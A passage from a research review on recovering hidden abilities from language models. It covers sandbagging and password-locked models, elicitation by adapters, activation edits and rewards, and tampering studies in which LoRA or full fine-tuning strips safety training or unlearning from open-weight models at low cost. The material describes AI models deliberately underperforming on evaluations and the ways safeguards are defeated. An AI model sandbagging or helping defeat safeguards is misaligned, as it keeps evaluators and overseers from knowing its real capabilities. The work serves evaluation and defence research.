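The results depended heavily on which heads were chosen. On MMLU, switching off the selected heads raised Mistral-24B to 53.0% and Qwen3-32B to 64.8%, while switching off random ones left them at 22.4% and 27.1%. Training a small set of weights on the selected heads brought the models to 71.4% and 70.3%, which was better than full fine-tuning. The same training on random heads reached only 55.1% and 49.7%, which was worse than LoRA.

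The head method had information that fine-tuning did not, because it compared honest and sandbagging behaviour on hundreds of questions, so its results do not show that training fewer weights is better. For the locked models, the researchers used prefilled answers in place of honest ones. They therefore did not need the password, but they still needed a way to make the model partly honest.

Adjusting a small number of weights can also produce a high-rank change. Switching off a head with 128 outputs removes a component of rank up to 128 from the matrix applied to those outputs. A rank-16 adapter on that matrix cannot reproduce this exactly, though it has far more than 257 weights. Full fine-tuning can, but it still scored lower on average. With four demonstrations, the difficulty was evidently finding the right change, and having more weights to adjust didn't solve it.

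Le and colleagues looked at how simple a lock is from the inside. They ran each model in its honest and its locked state on about 40 questions, averaged the activations for each state, and took the difference. This gives one direction per layer. To see how many distinct directions there were, they put the directions from all the layers they examined into a matrix and computed its effective rank from the singular values:

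effective rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …)

If three singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 3. In five models with 18 to 29 layers each, the effective rank was between 3.7 and 7.0, so the layers mostly shared a few directions.

Their unlocking method, reference-grafting, changes a single coordinate of the activation vector h at each of a few layers:

h′ = h − (hᵀv)v + tv

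In this formula, v is the direction for that layer and t is the average coordinate along v when the model is honest. The edit replaces the current coordinate with t. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, grafting at five layers recovered 94–101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, while fine-tuning recovered 90–103%.

In one model, the coordinate was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As Le and colleagues moved the coordinate from the locked value towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then rose sharply. This helps explain why ordinary steering vectors had failed, since they add a fixed amount that may not move the coordinate past that threshold.

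Whether an edit recovers a hidden ability also depends on the layer where it is made. According to Tan and colleagues, early layers write a signal to underperform into one direction, and a later layer uses it when the answer is computed. If an edit comes too early, later layers write the signal again, and if it comes too late, the answer is already fixed. Between those points, an edit at one layer recovered the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. An evaluator who trains an adapter doesn't need to know which layers these are, as long as the adapter covers them. Tan and colleagues cite work by Mack, Panickssery and Turner, who recovered locked abilities with rank-one adapters on the attention output matrices of a range of layers.

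All of this suggests that ordinary adapters have enough capacity to undo such locks. Le and colleagues made their locks with LoRA, so each locked matrix is W + BA, and a second adapter equal to −BA would restore the original. An adapter of the same rank on the same matrices can therefore always undo the lock in principle, which makes these models an easy test for adapters. Greenblatt and colleagues trained all the weights to make their locks, so a low-rank adapter is not guaranteed to be able to undo them.

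Even random changes to a model's weights sometimes recover hidden abilities. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) added increasing amounts of random noise to models' weights. Enough noise ruins any model, but a little may disrupt the sandbagging before it damages the ability. The best score with noise was at most 1.14 times the original score for honest models, and from 1.18 to more than 10 times for sandbagging models. For password-locked models, they used random, untrained rank-8 LoRA adapters as the noise, and the best score was 5.0 times the original on a mathematics lock and 3.1 times on a WMDP lock.

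In later tests, adding noise recovered at most 3% of the gap on Le and colleagues' eleven models. Taylor and colleagues also tested it and found an average ratio of 1.09 on tasks where Cedar and Oak were sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where they weren't, a difference too small to tell the two cases apart.

### Are artificial locks too easy to undo?

An ability may be harder to recover when a model hides it for its own reasons, or because of something in its pretraining, than when researchers have trained the model to hide it with a few passes of fine-tuning. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning changes a model's existing circuits only slightly, and Jain and colleagues found the same in their artificial tasks. Sandbagging that developed during the main training could be more deeply embedded.

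Greenblatt and colleagues tested this on models with only 18 million weights, trained to apply sequences of simple functions to a row of digits. Some models learned the task first and were then locked by fine-tuning, while others learned the locked behaviour from the start. The models locked from the start took two to four times as much data to unlock, but the amount was still small. If larger models behave the same way, an adapter's capacity should not be the obstacle, since even a rank-16 adapter has room for thousands of demonstrations.

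But password-locked models may also be easier to unlock than models that hide abilities in other ways. Researchers make them by training a model to do the task well when the password is present, so the good behaviour is recently trained and easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues expect that a natural hidden ability may be less prominent and need more data. Taylor and colleagues add that a model which sandbags in pursuit of a goal might resist elicitation, for example by performing well whenever it detects training and underperforming elsewhere. Their locked models could not do this because they had only learned a fixed rule about when to do badly.

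Some evidence comes from a less artificial case, in which nobody had trained the model to sandbag. Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion weights, to do its best on mathematics problems, but let it come across a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. Its score fell. Adding random rank-8 noise then raised the score by a factor of 1.5, compared with 1.08 when the note instead warned against doing badly. Because the prompt caused the sandbagging, the result provides little evidence about hiding that is built into the weights.

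Le and colleagues trained another group of models to underperform by rewarding wrong answers on what looked like tests, instead of giving the models answers to copy. These locks were about as low-dimensional as the others, and grafting undid them. But when the models wrote free text, the suppression was spread over many tokens, and grafting failed on three of four models unless it also damaged fluency.

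How well a hidden ability can be recovered also depends more on how the model came to hide it than on what the ability is. Le and colleagues used school science questions to find the direction of a lock, then used that direction to recover dangerous knowledge. But a direction from a model that had been told to underperform recovered about 0% on a password-locked model. Success with one kind of artificial sandbagging is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on another kind, and even weaker evidence that it will work on sandbagging that arises naturally.

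Circuit breaking can make a lock much harder to undo. Grafting failed completely on Le and colleagues' circuit-broken models, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap. Yet in Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments, both LoRA and full fine-tuning scored higher on the circuit-broken models than on the plain password-locked ones. Nobody has explained the difference. If researchers can't predict which of two artificial locks will be harder to undo, they can hardly predict how a natural one would behave.

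### When good demonstrations are lacking

Most of these successes depended on correct demonstrations. Evaluators may have none for the abilities that worry them most, either because the model is better than the people testing it or because, as Taylor and colleagues note of open-ended research, nobody can easily produce a good example answer. Demonstrations from another model can also disrupt the style of reasoning a model has learned.

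Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock their models by training them on answers from Llama-7B, which were often wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but usually well below their own scores with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. They probably outperformed Llama-7B because they could not imitate all of its mistakes. The researchers point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, so those tests may have underestimated its abilities.

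Because Greenblatt and colleagues trained all the model's weights, their experiment does not show how an adapter would respond to a weak teacher. A small adapter might copy fewer of the teacher's mistakes, or it might learn to perform only as well as the teacher and leave the rest of the model's ability hidden. An evaluator who has only weak demonstrations can't assume that results from good ones will carry over.

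Methods that edit activations need an example of honest behaviour rather than correct answers. Le and colleagues usually got this example by giving the model its password, which a real evaluator would not have. When they used no password, recovery on dangerous knowledge fell to about 28%.

Weak demonstrations can still be a useful start. Greenblatt and colleagues briefly trained locked models on answers of middling quality, then rewarded them for correct ones. The models often reached a high score in fewer steps than with rewards alone, although the method worked best when the imitation stopped before the model's score had peaked. Tan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ryd and others that also combines weak demonstrations with reinforcement learning. With this approach, the evaluator only needs to recognise a good answer, which is often much easier than writing one.

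## When the training signal is a reward

An evaluator without good demonstrations can still use reinforcement learning, which needs only scores for the model's own attempts. It might suit adapters especially well, because a score gives the model much less to store than a worked solution does.

### How much one score can teach

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses policy gradients. The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and each attempt earns a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's own reward to get its advantage. If 8 of 32 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. Each attempt then contributes an update

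G = S · Adv

Here Adv is the advantage and S is the gradient of the attempt's log probability. Moving the weights along S makes the attempt more likely, so training moves them that way when the advantage is positive and the opposite way when it is negative.

S can contain billions of numbers, but it depends only on the model and on the text the model wrote. The program could compute it without knowing whether the answer was right. Thinking Machines Lab concludes that an update can carry information about the reward only through the advantage, which is a single number:

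I(G; R | history) ≤ H(Adv) ≤ log₂ B

I is the number of bits the update carries about the reward rule R, given the training so far. H(Adv) is the uncertainty in the advantage before grading, and B is the number of values the advantage can take. With two possible values, the limit is one bit per attempt. Subtracting the group average creates more possible values, but 32 right-or-wrong scores still contain at most 32 bits. The limit is lower when the result is predictable, so a model that succeeds 90% of the time learns at most 0.47 bits per attempt. If a model never attempts a task, there are no attempts to reinforce, whichever weights the evaluator trains.

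In one of the lab's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems, so it could learn at most 320,000 bits from the rewards. A rank-1 adapter for this 8-billion-weight model has about 3 million weights. At the earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight, the adapter can store about 6 million bits, nearly 20 times that maximum. Demonstrations of the same length would carry about 1,000 times as much information as the rewards, since an attempt often runs to thousands of tokens and each token of a demonstration carries about a bit.

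The lab applies the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained with rewards. Training took 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or 5.3 million attempts. The lab predicts that a low-rank adapter could reproduce the result.

The one-bit limit may apply only to policy gradients. A method that also trained the model to predict how its environment responds could learn much more from each attempt. A limit on how much a model can learn from rewards also doesn't guarantee that a low-rank change can express what it learns. Switching off one attention head, for example, is simple to describe but can be a high-rank change. So experiments are needed to tell whether rank 1 is enough in practice.

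### Rank 1 on mathematics problems

Thinking Machines Lab trained the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and on MATH, a harder set. The lab avoided Qwen models because their pretraining included data that improves their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what the rewards add. It swept learning rates separately for LoRA and full fine-tuning. LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning even at rank 1, as far as the lab could tell given the noise in reinforcement learning. LoRA also worked well over a wider range of learning rates, which helps an evaluator who can do only a few runs.

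The lab then trained Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a larger and generally harder dataset. With the best learning rate for each setting, the model improved in almost the same way under full fine-tuning as it did with adapters of different ranks. It also scored similarly on problems that were not in the training data, taken from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. Under both methods, the model began to write longer reasoning, check its own work and backtrack when an approach failed. The lab cut off attempts at 8,192 tokens, so the experiment doesn't cover reasoning beyond that length.

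*Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford course project by Gernitis, tried to test the capacity argument directly. Gernitis trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on MATH using three kinds of feedback: one score per attempt, one score per reasoning step, and one score per token from a larger model. Each combination of feedback and rank had three runs. If capacity were the limit, denser feedback should need a higher rank. With one score per attempt, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 55.0% at rank 1 and to 55.3% with full fine-tuning. With one score per token, accuracy reached 42.7% at rank 1 and 42.0% with full fine-tuning.

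Gernitis concludes that the capacity argument is false, but the experiment was too small to show this. Each run had 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, or under 2.5 million tokens. A rank-1 adapter on this model has roughly a million weights, so it would have had room for most of the information even if every token had carried one bit. The result supports the practical claim that rank 1 can be enough, although the test had only 100 questions and rank 4 scored 8 points lower than rank 1, presumably by chance.

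Scoring each reasoning step taught the model to write more and more steps until it ran out of tokens before giving an answer. Accuracy fell to about zero with both adapters and full fine-tuning, so an evaluator who sees a collapse like this should check the reward before blaming the adapter.

Some earlier results also favour adapters. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning when researchers trained LLaMA-7B on human preferences. The *Tina* models, which have 1.5 billion weights and were trained using LoRA and rewards, were competitive with the best reward-trained models built on the same base. The *Tina* result is weaker evidence because it compares models trained by different groups.

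### Thirteen weights

If rewards carry so little information, even a rank-1 adapter may be far larger than necessary. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced a method called TinyLoRA to find out how small an adapter can be. It changes each weight matrix to

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, truncated to the r largest singular values (r = 2 in most of the experiments). The P matrices are random r × r matrices that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the u numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which set how much of each P matrix to add. The update therefore recombines directions that are already prominent in W.

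Several matrices can share the same v. Without sharing, a model with 80 layers and seven matrices in each would need at least 560 trained numbers. If all the matrices share one v, training a single number can change the whole model. The approach resembles Aghajanyan and colleagues' random projections, but it works within the main directions of each matrix and trains on rewards instead of labels.

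Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 8,523 difficult mathematics problems and tested them on six sets of problems, including GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2024. They tried seven learning rates and used the best one for each adapter size, averaged over three random seeds. The table shows the average score across the six tests, in percent:

| Weights trained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
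|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| 6,272 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
| 100,352 | 54.6 | 55.0 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

On the instruct model, training 13 parameters (26 bytes) produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87% of it. On the mathematics model, whose results get less attention, 196 parameters produced only 29% of the gain, and 100,352 produced 80%, which was 4.5 points short of full fine-tuning. On AIME 2024, the largest adapter scored 30% and full fine-tuning scored 40%.

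Two small tests account for most of that gap. AIME 2024 has 30 problems and AMC 2023, another competition, has 40, so full fine-tuning's lead on each is about three problems. Morris and colleagues took the full fine-tuning scores from a paper by Zeng and others, whose training settings they mostly followed. Differences between the two sets of runs could have widened or narrowed the gap. Even 100,352 weights is far fewer than an ordinary rank-1 adapter has on a model this size, so these results don't show that LoRA itself would have fallen short.

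Supervised fine-tuning worked much less well with so few weights. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, reinforcement learning raised the instruct model's score from 76% to 91% with 13 weights and 95% with 120, while supervised fine-tuning reached only 83% and 84%. Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that a demonstration doesn't show which of its details matter, so the model has to learn the phrasing along with the method. With rewards, only the features that make an answer correct correlate with success across many attempts, and the effects of the rest tend to cancel out.

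Some of the gain on GSM8K may have little to do with reasoning. The instruct model scored 76% before training in this experiment, but Zeng and others report 88.2%. A gap that large probably comes from how the researchers prompted the model or marked its answers, and training a few weights could close it by teaching the model the expected format. Morris and colleagues themselves suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

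### Had the models seen the problems before?

In experiments by Morris and colleagues, Qwen models generally needed about a tenth as many trained weights as Llama models to reach the same performance. With 100 trained weights on models of about 3 billion weights, Qwen averaged 74% on GSM8K and Llama 60%. With fewer than five trained weights, Llama barely improved. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models may have been pretrained on similar problems.

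Earlier exposure would make these results less impressive as examples of learning, but they would still be relevant to an evaluator looking for hidden abilities. If a model already has a hidden ability and training 13 parameters brings it out, a small adapter was enough for elicitation. The result is much weaker evidence about skills the model has only partly learned. Thinking Machines Lab's experiments on Llama are better evidence for such skills, because a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning on a model without Qwen's apparent earlier exposure, though the adapter had millions of weights.

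In Gernitis's experiment, too, training seems to have made existing abilities more reliable. Before training, the model solved 53.5% of problems in at least one of four tries. Afterwards, it solved about 55% in a single try. The two tests used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the view that rewards mostly raise the probability of answers the model could already find.

### Comparisons in which LoRA did worse

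Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a gap even on mathematics. In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, they trained a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights on about 17,400 problems. They report average scores across six tests of 40.5% for the untrained model, 42.5% for LoRA at rank 32 and 44.9% for full fine-tuning. LoRA at rank 1 scored 40.5%, no better than the untrained model, while rank 16 reached 43.9%.

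Every method in the main comparison used a learning rate of 0.00001. Yin and colleagues also tried lower rates for LoRA but no higher ones. LoRA usually needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning, so it may have learned too slowly. The published averages are also higher than the plain means of the six scores. By the plain means, rank-32 LoRA left the model's score unchanged at 36.6%, while full fine-tuning raised it to 38.8%.

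Limited capacity is unlikely to explain plain LoRA's result at rank 32. DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, scored 46.6% at the same rank and learning rate, beating full fine-tuning. DoRA's advantage over plain LoRA almost disappeared on a model with 7 billion weights, where DoRA scored 55.0% and LoRA 54.8%. Yin and colleagues did not report full fine-tuning for that model.

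A higher rank can even make reinforcement learning fail. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, trained Qwen3-8B on 5,399 of the hardest DeepMath problems, going through them once. All ranks used the same learning rate:

| LoRA rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% |
| 4 | 79.3% |
| 8 | 78.1% |
| 16 | 76.2% |
| 32 | 77.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% |
| 128 | 4.7% |
| 256 | 2.3% |

Full fine-tuning scored 77.3% with the same random seed. Over three seeds it averaged 73.2% with a standard deviation of 7.6 points, so rank 1's lead may be due to chance. The collapse at rank 128 is far too large to be explained by chance. Larger batches made the collapse worse, and rank 64 collapsed too. Doubling the number of attempts per problem raised rank 256's score to only 6.6%.

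Thinking Machines Lab saw no such collapse at rank 128 on the same model, so the training recipe must be at least partly responsible. Kazakov and Javat say that tuning each rank separately could move the point of failure. In their setup, every method also collapsed when they kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it during training. The high-rank adapters made little use of their extra capacity. By one measure, updates effectively used about 5 directions at rank 8 and about 18 at rank 256. An evaluator who raises the rank to be safe could therefore cause a run to fail and mistake the failure for a missing ability.

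Kazakov and Javat also trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same problems, but it stayed below 4% with every adapter they tried. They suggest that the best type of adapter may depend on how much pretraining a model has had, since Qwen3 had more than twice as much as Llama. A simpler possibility is that Llama solved too few of these problems for rewards to help. Kazakov and Javat ran full fine-tuning only on Qwen3, so their results don't show whether it would have worked better than adapters on Llama.

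### Code, puzzles and long tasks

Mathematics is convenient for these experiments because a program can check the answer, but evaluators also care about hacking, programming and other work that takes many steps. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusions to mathematics. There is less evidence on other tasks, and it is more mixed.

On logic puzzles, Kazakov and Javat found that full fine-tuning scored much higher than a rank-8 LoRA adapter, at 19.1% against 11.8%. DoRA scored 16.6%. QuanTA, an adapter that combines small blocks of weights into a high-rank change, scored highest at 20.6%, although it trains less than 0.5% as many weights as the model has. LoRA's lower score therefore probably doesn't reflect a general limit on small adapters. However, Kazakov and Javat ran each method only once and did no separate learning-rate sweep for LoRA.

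For code, the best evidence comes from Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They used rewards to train rank-64 adapters on a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, covering mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. For the queries, the model could explore the database for up to five turns before answering. Zhu and colleagues then trained a TinyLoRA version to imitate each rank-64 model, which scored every token the TinyLoRA version wrote. The TinyLoRA versions kept 84–97% of the rank-64 models' accuracy.

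This shows that a very small update can hold much of what a larger adapter learns outside mathematics. But the percentages include everything the model could do before training, so the small update kept a smaller share of the improvement itself. Training on rewards alone was also a less effective way to find such an update. On mathematics, TinyLoRA earned about 10% more reward when it learned from the larger adapter than when it learned from rewards directly. The comparison stops at rank 64, so it doesn't show how much full fine-tuning would have added.

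Another reason Zhu and colleagues made the updates small is that an update of few bits cannot store the answers to hundreds of thousands of training problems. This let them calculate, with 95% confidence, a minimum accuracy on new problems of the same kind. In the four areas, this minimum was 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's accuracy. An evaluator can use such a guarantee to rule out memorised answers as the explanation for a higher score, although it doesn't show whether the model already had the ability.

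The one-bit argument implies that agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal, should put little strain on an adapter's capacity, since an attempt with 50 actions and one final score still gives at most one bit. But a single score doesn't show which actions caused a failure, so the model may need a great many attempts to learn anything, whether it is trained with an adapter or with full fine-tuning.

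*SRPO* (2026) presents a way to learn more from each attempt. The model writes a few notes on what went right or wrong, and the program puts them at the start of the prompt. With the notes in the prompt, the model scores each token of an attempt it made without them, and training moves it towards what it would have written with them. On AIME 2024, a rank-128 LoRA adapter trained this way reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning scored 73.3% on 30 problems, so the difference is less than one problem. The method also improved results on agent tasks with 10 to 50 actions, but this comparison with LoRA was on mathematics.

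Results from supervised training suggest that LoRA may fall short of full fine-tuning on long tasks. *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow multi-step customer service procedures, such as handling insurance claims, and had another model grade the conversations. Full fine-tuning beat LoRA at ranks 32 and 128 on every criterion in all three areas. On insurance claims, it led by an average of 2.17 points over LoRA at rank 32 and 1.93 at rank 128, so quadrupling the rank closed only about a tenth of the gap.

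The insurance dataset had 2,700 conversations. Even at 5,000 tokens each, they would carry about 13.5 million bits, while a rank-32 adapter on this model can store about 174 million. Lack of capacity is therefore unlikely to have caused the gap, so training with rewards, which carry less information, would not necessarily remove it. Researchers could test this by using rewards to train the model on the same procedures, once with an adapter and once with full fine-tuning.

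## Removing safeguards with adapters and with full fine-tuning

A safeguard can hide an ability much as a password lock does. A model that refuses certain requests may still be able to answer them, and a little more training can make it do so. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activations to defeat its safeguards. Anyone who has the weights can do this, either with an adapter or by training every weight. Experiments on tampering therefore compare the two methods in the setting where a missed ability could do the most harm.

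### The first cheap removals

Meta put Llama 2-Chat through extensive safety training before releasing it in 2023. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had undone this training with LoRA, using one graphics processor and less than $200. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests, or 95%. After the LoRA fine-tuning, it refused five. On an older test, AdvBench, it refused 5 of 520. Refusals also fell for requests to break copyright, which the fine-tuning data had not covered. With those included, the model refused 1.9% of requests.

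The model did not get worse at other things. Its score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Lermen and colleagues did not try full fine-tuning, but it could hardly have removed many more refusals, because the adapter had already cut the refusal rate to about 1%.

The cost soon fell further. According to *Badllama 3* (2024), removing the safety training from the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 took 45 minutes and less than $2.50 with standard methods. The result fits in an adapter file of under 100 megabytes, which people can add to their own copy of Llama 3. A fully fine-tuned copy would be more than a thousand times as large, so adapters make tampering easier to share as well as cheaper.

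### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of the two methods. It covers 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five are versions of one Llama model to which other teams had added defences. For almost every combination of model and tampering method, the researchers ran 40 trials with different settings. They discarded any trial that cut the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth, and kept the most harmful remaining trial.

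They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, in which another language model reads each answer to a harmful request and scores it from 0 to 1. An answer scores higher if it is specific and convincing, and a refusal scores 0. These are the mean scores for the six methods that trained models on harmful examples:

| Method | Weights trained | Mean harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | Adapter | 0.84 |
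| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | All | 0.82 |
| Ordinary harmful fine-tuning | Adapter | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | Adapter | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | All | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, style modulation | Adapter | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals. The competing-objectives version was the most harmful method on 14 of the 21 models, and it trained only an adapter. On the same data, ordinary full fine-tuning and LoRA differed by 0.01, while the three kinds of jailbreak-tuning, which all used adapters, differed by up to 0.08. The training data therefore mattered more than the number of trainable weights.

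The comparison was fair to LoRA in one important way, since the search covered the same wide range of learning rates for both methods. It was less able to detect a small difference, because every model reached at least 0.74 under its most effective method, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Scores this high make it hard to tell which method is stronger. The means could also hide larger gaps in opposite directions on individual models, as Tang and colleagues' average did.

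The other three methods were full fine-tuning on harmless text, LoRA on harmless text, and an attack that adjusts a model's activations without changing its weights. Even training on harmless text made the models more harmful, with little loss of ability.

Hossain and colleagues also tried two larger models, but only with adapters. Ordinary LoRA brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller Llama model. Jailbreak-tuning brought Qwen3-32B to 0.88. Adapters therefore still work at that size, but the LoRA runs on the larger models used different training data, so the higher scores are not proof that large models are easier to tamper with. Full fine-tuning might have done better on the larger models, although a score of 0.93 leaves little room for improvement.

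In at least one earlier comparison, adapters reduced safety more than full fine-tuning did. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (2024) looked at models that take both images and text, whose training data turned out to contain some harmful examples. The LoRA versions were consistently less safe than the fully fine-tuned ones, though about equally helpful. After the researchers removed the harmful examples and trained again, the two methods gave similar results. The researchers suggest that LoRA learns more from a small amount of data, so a few harmful examples affect it more.

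### Why lost ability needs a limit

The limit on lost ability greatly changed what Hossain and colleagues counted as success. Without the limit, the most harmful fully fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Questions on that test have up to ten possible answers, so the model was not far above guessing. The grader gave its answers to harmful requests high scores, but the model had lost most of the knowledge that would make those answers useful.

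This is a particular risk when comparing full fine-tuning with adapters. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning usually makes a model forget more, so a comparison based only on harmfulness could favour a full fine-tuning run that complies with every request but retains less knowledge than the best LoRA run.

MMLU-Pro is an imperfect check on what a model has lost. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least a tenth, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming fell by that much in 79–89% of cases. But changes in MMLU-Pro did not correlate with changes on LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research. A tampered model could stay within the MMLU-Pro limit and still have lost the skill a misuser wanted. Evaluators concerned with one dangerous ability need to measure it before and after training.

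### Undoing unlearning

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, while unlearning is supposed to remove some of it. Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They saved eight versions of the model from each method and added one published by other researchers, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five kinds of prompt-based attack and six kinds of tampering, including LoRA and full fine-tuning. They measured the model's knowledge with WMDP's four-choice biology questions.

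The original model scored 70%. The best version from each of the eight unlearning methods scored between 24% and 32%, close to guessing. After the most effective tampering, seven of the eight scored between 57% and 71%. No model ended up more than one percentage point above the original, as one would expect if fine-tuning restored old knowledge and taught little that was new.

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning can undo these methods within 16 steps, although they also list runs of 25 steps for full fine-tuning and 50 for LoRA. For six of the eight methods, a single step of full fine-tuning raised the score by more than 25 points. The training text for that step contained no hazardous biology, so it could hardly have taught the model the missing answers.

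To find out how similar the attacks were, Che and colleagues made a table of how much each attack raised each model's score. They analysed it with principal component analysis, which finds a few patterns that can be combined in different amounts to reproduce most of a table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. The largest grouped LoRA and full fine-tuning together and separated them from all the other attacks.

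But the two methods were less alike than this suggests. When the researchers grouped the attacks by how closely their results were correlated, LoRA and full fine-tuning were further apart than prompt-based attacks were from attacks on activations. Full fine-tuning runs also varied a lot, so part of the distance may come from the settings of each run. The learning rates for LoRA were only one to five times those for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab recommends about ten times, so some LoRA runs may have learned too slowly.

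Neither fine-tuning method did better on every model. Counting the better of the two results for each model, fine-tuning matched or beat the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 models. It matched or beat a private attack developed by the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Someone who tried only one method could not count on the same results.

### Training a model to resist tampering

The one unlearning method that held up in these tests was TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, designed it to withstand fine-tuning. It starts with an ordinary unlearning step. It then simulates attacks on the model again and again, and adjusts the weights each time so that the attack would have gone worse. In symbols, it looks for the weights θ that minimise

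λ · (average of L₁(attack(θ)) over the simulated attacks) + L₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after up to 64 steps of simulated fine-tuning. L₁ is low if that model still can't predict hazardous text, and L₂ is low if the unattacked model works normally. The weight λ sets how much resistance counts compared with ordinary ability.

Calculating exactly how the starting weights affect the result of an attack takes too much computation, because the effect has to be traced back through every training step. TAR instead calculates the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the starting weights, as though the attack had only added a fixed amount to them.

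The choice of L₁ mattered. An earlier approach maximized the attacker's error, but the model learned to make the error shoot up in the first few steps, and then the attack recovered. Tamirisa and colleagues instead trained the attacked model to spread its predictions as evenly as possible over all tokens. By the end of training, this kept the simulated attacks from making progress at any step.

On the WMDP biology questions, a model treated with RMU, an ordinary unlearning method, scored 31.2% before the attacks and 64.9% on average after them. With TAR, the score rose only from 28.1% to 35.2%, averaged over 26 kinds of attack, but TAR also lowered the model's score on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. A larger λ made the model more resistant to the attacks but reduced its ability further.

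Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) found in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that TAR and another defence, RepNoise, could fail when the tests changed slightly. Shuffling the training examples or using another program for the same training could be enough. They compare claims of tamper resistance to the ratings for safes. One rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. A developer who claims that a model resists tampering should likewise specify which kinds of tampering it resists, and how much.

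Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the problem to a bug that made their tests reuse data orderings from TAR's training. With the bug fixed, TAR still held up for 500 steps of fine-tuning, but at 1,000 steps the outcome depended on the data order. They now claim resistance to hundreds of steps, where they had claimed thousands.

TAR also makes models less capable, which may explain some of its resistance. Che and colleagues found that TAR models often had trouble writing fluently, scoring 0.12 on a conversation test where the original model scored 0.78. Hossain and colleagues measured 18% on MMLU-Pro for a published TAR model before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but the score rose only to 24% with a more lenient grader.

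Other defences have done no better. Hossain and colleagues applied seven defences, including TAR, to three models each, and none resisted all the tampering methods while preserving ability. Two made the Llama models nearly useless on MMLU-Pro and still left them easy to tamper with. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that a newer defence, SEAM, is also brittle to simple variations in fine-tuning, and describes methods that got past both SEAM and TAR without any training.

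### Does a defence against one method stop the other?

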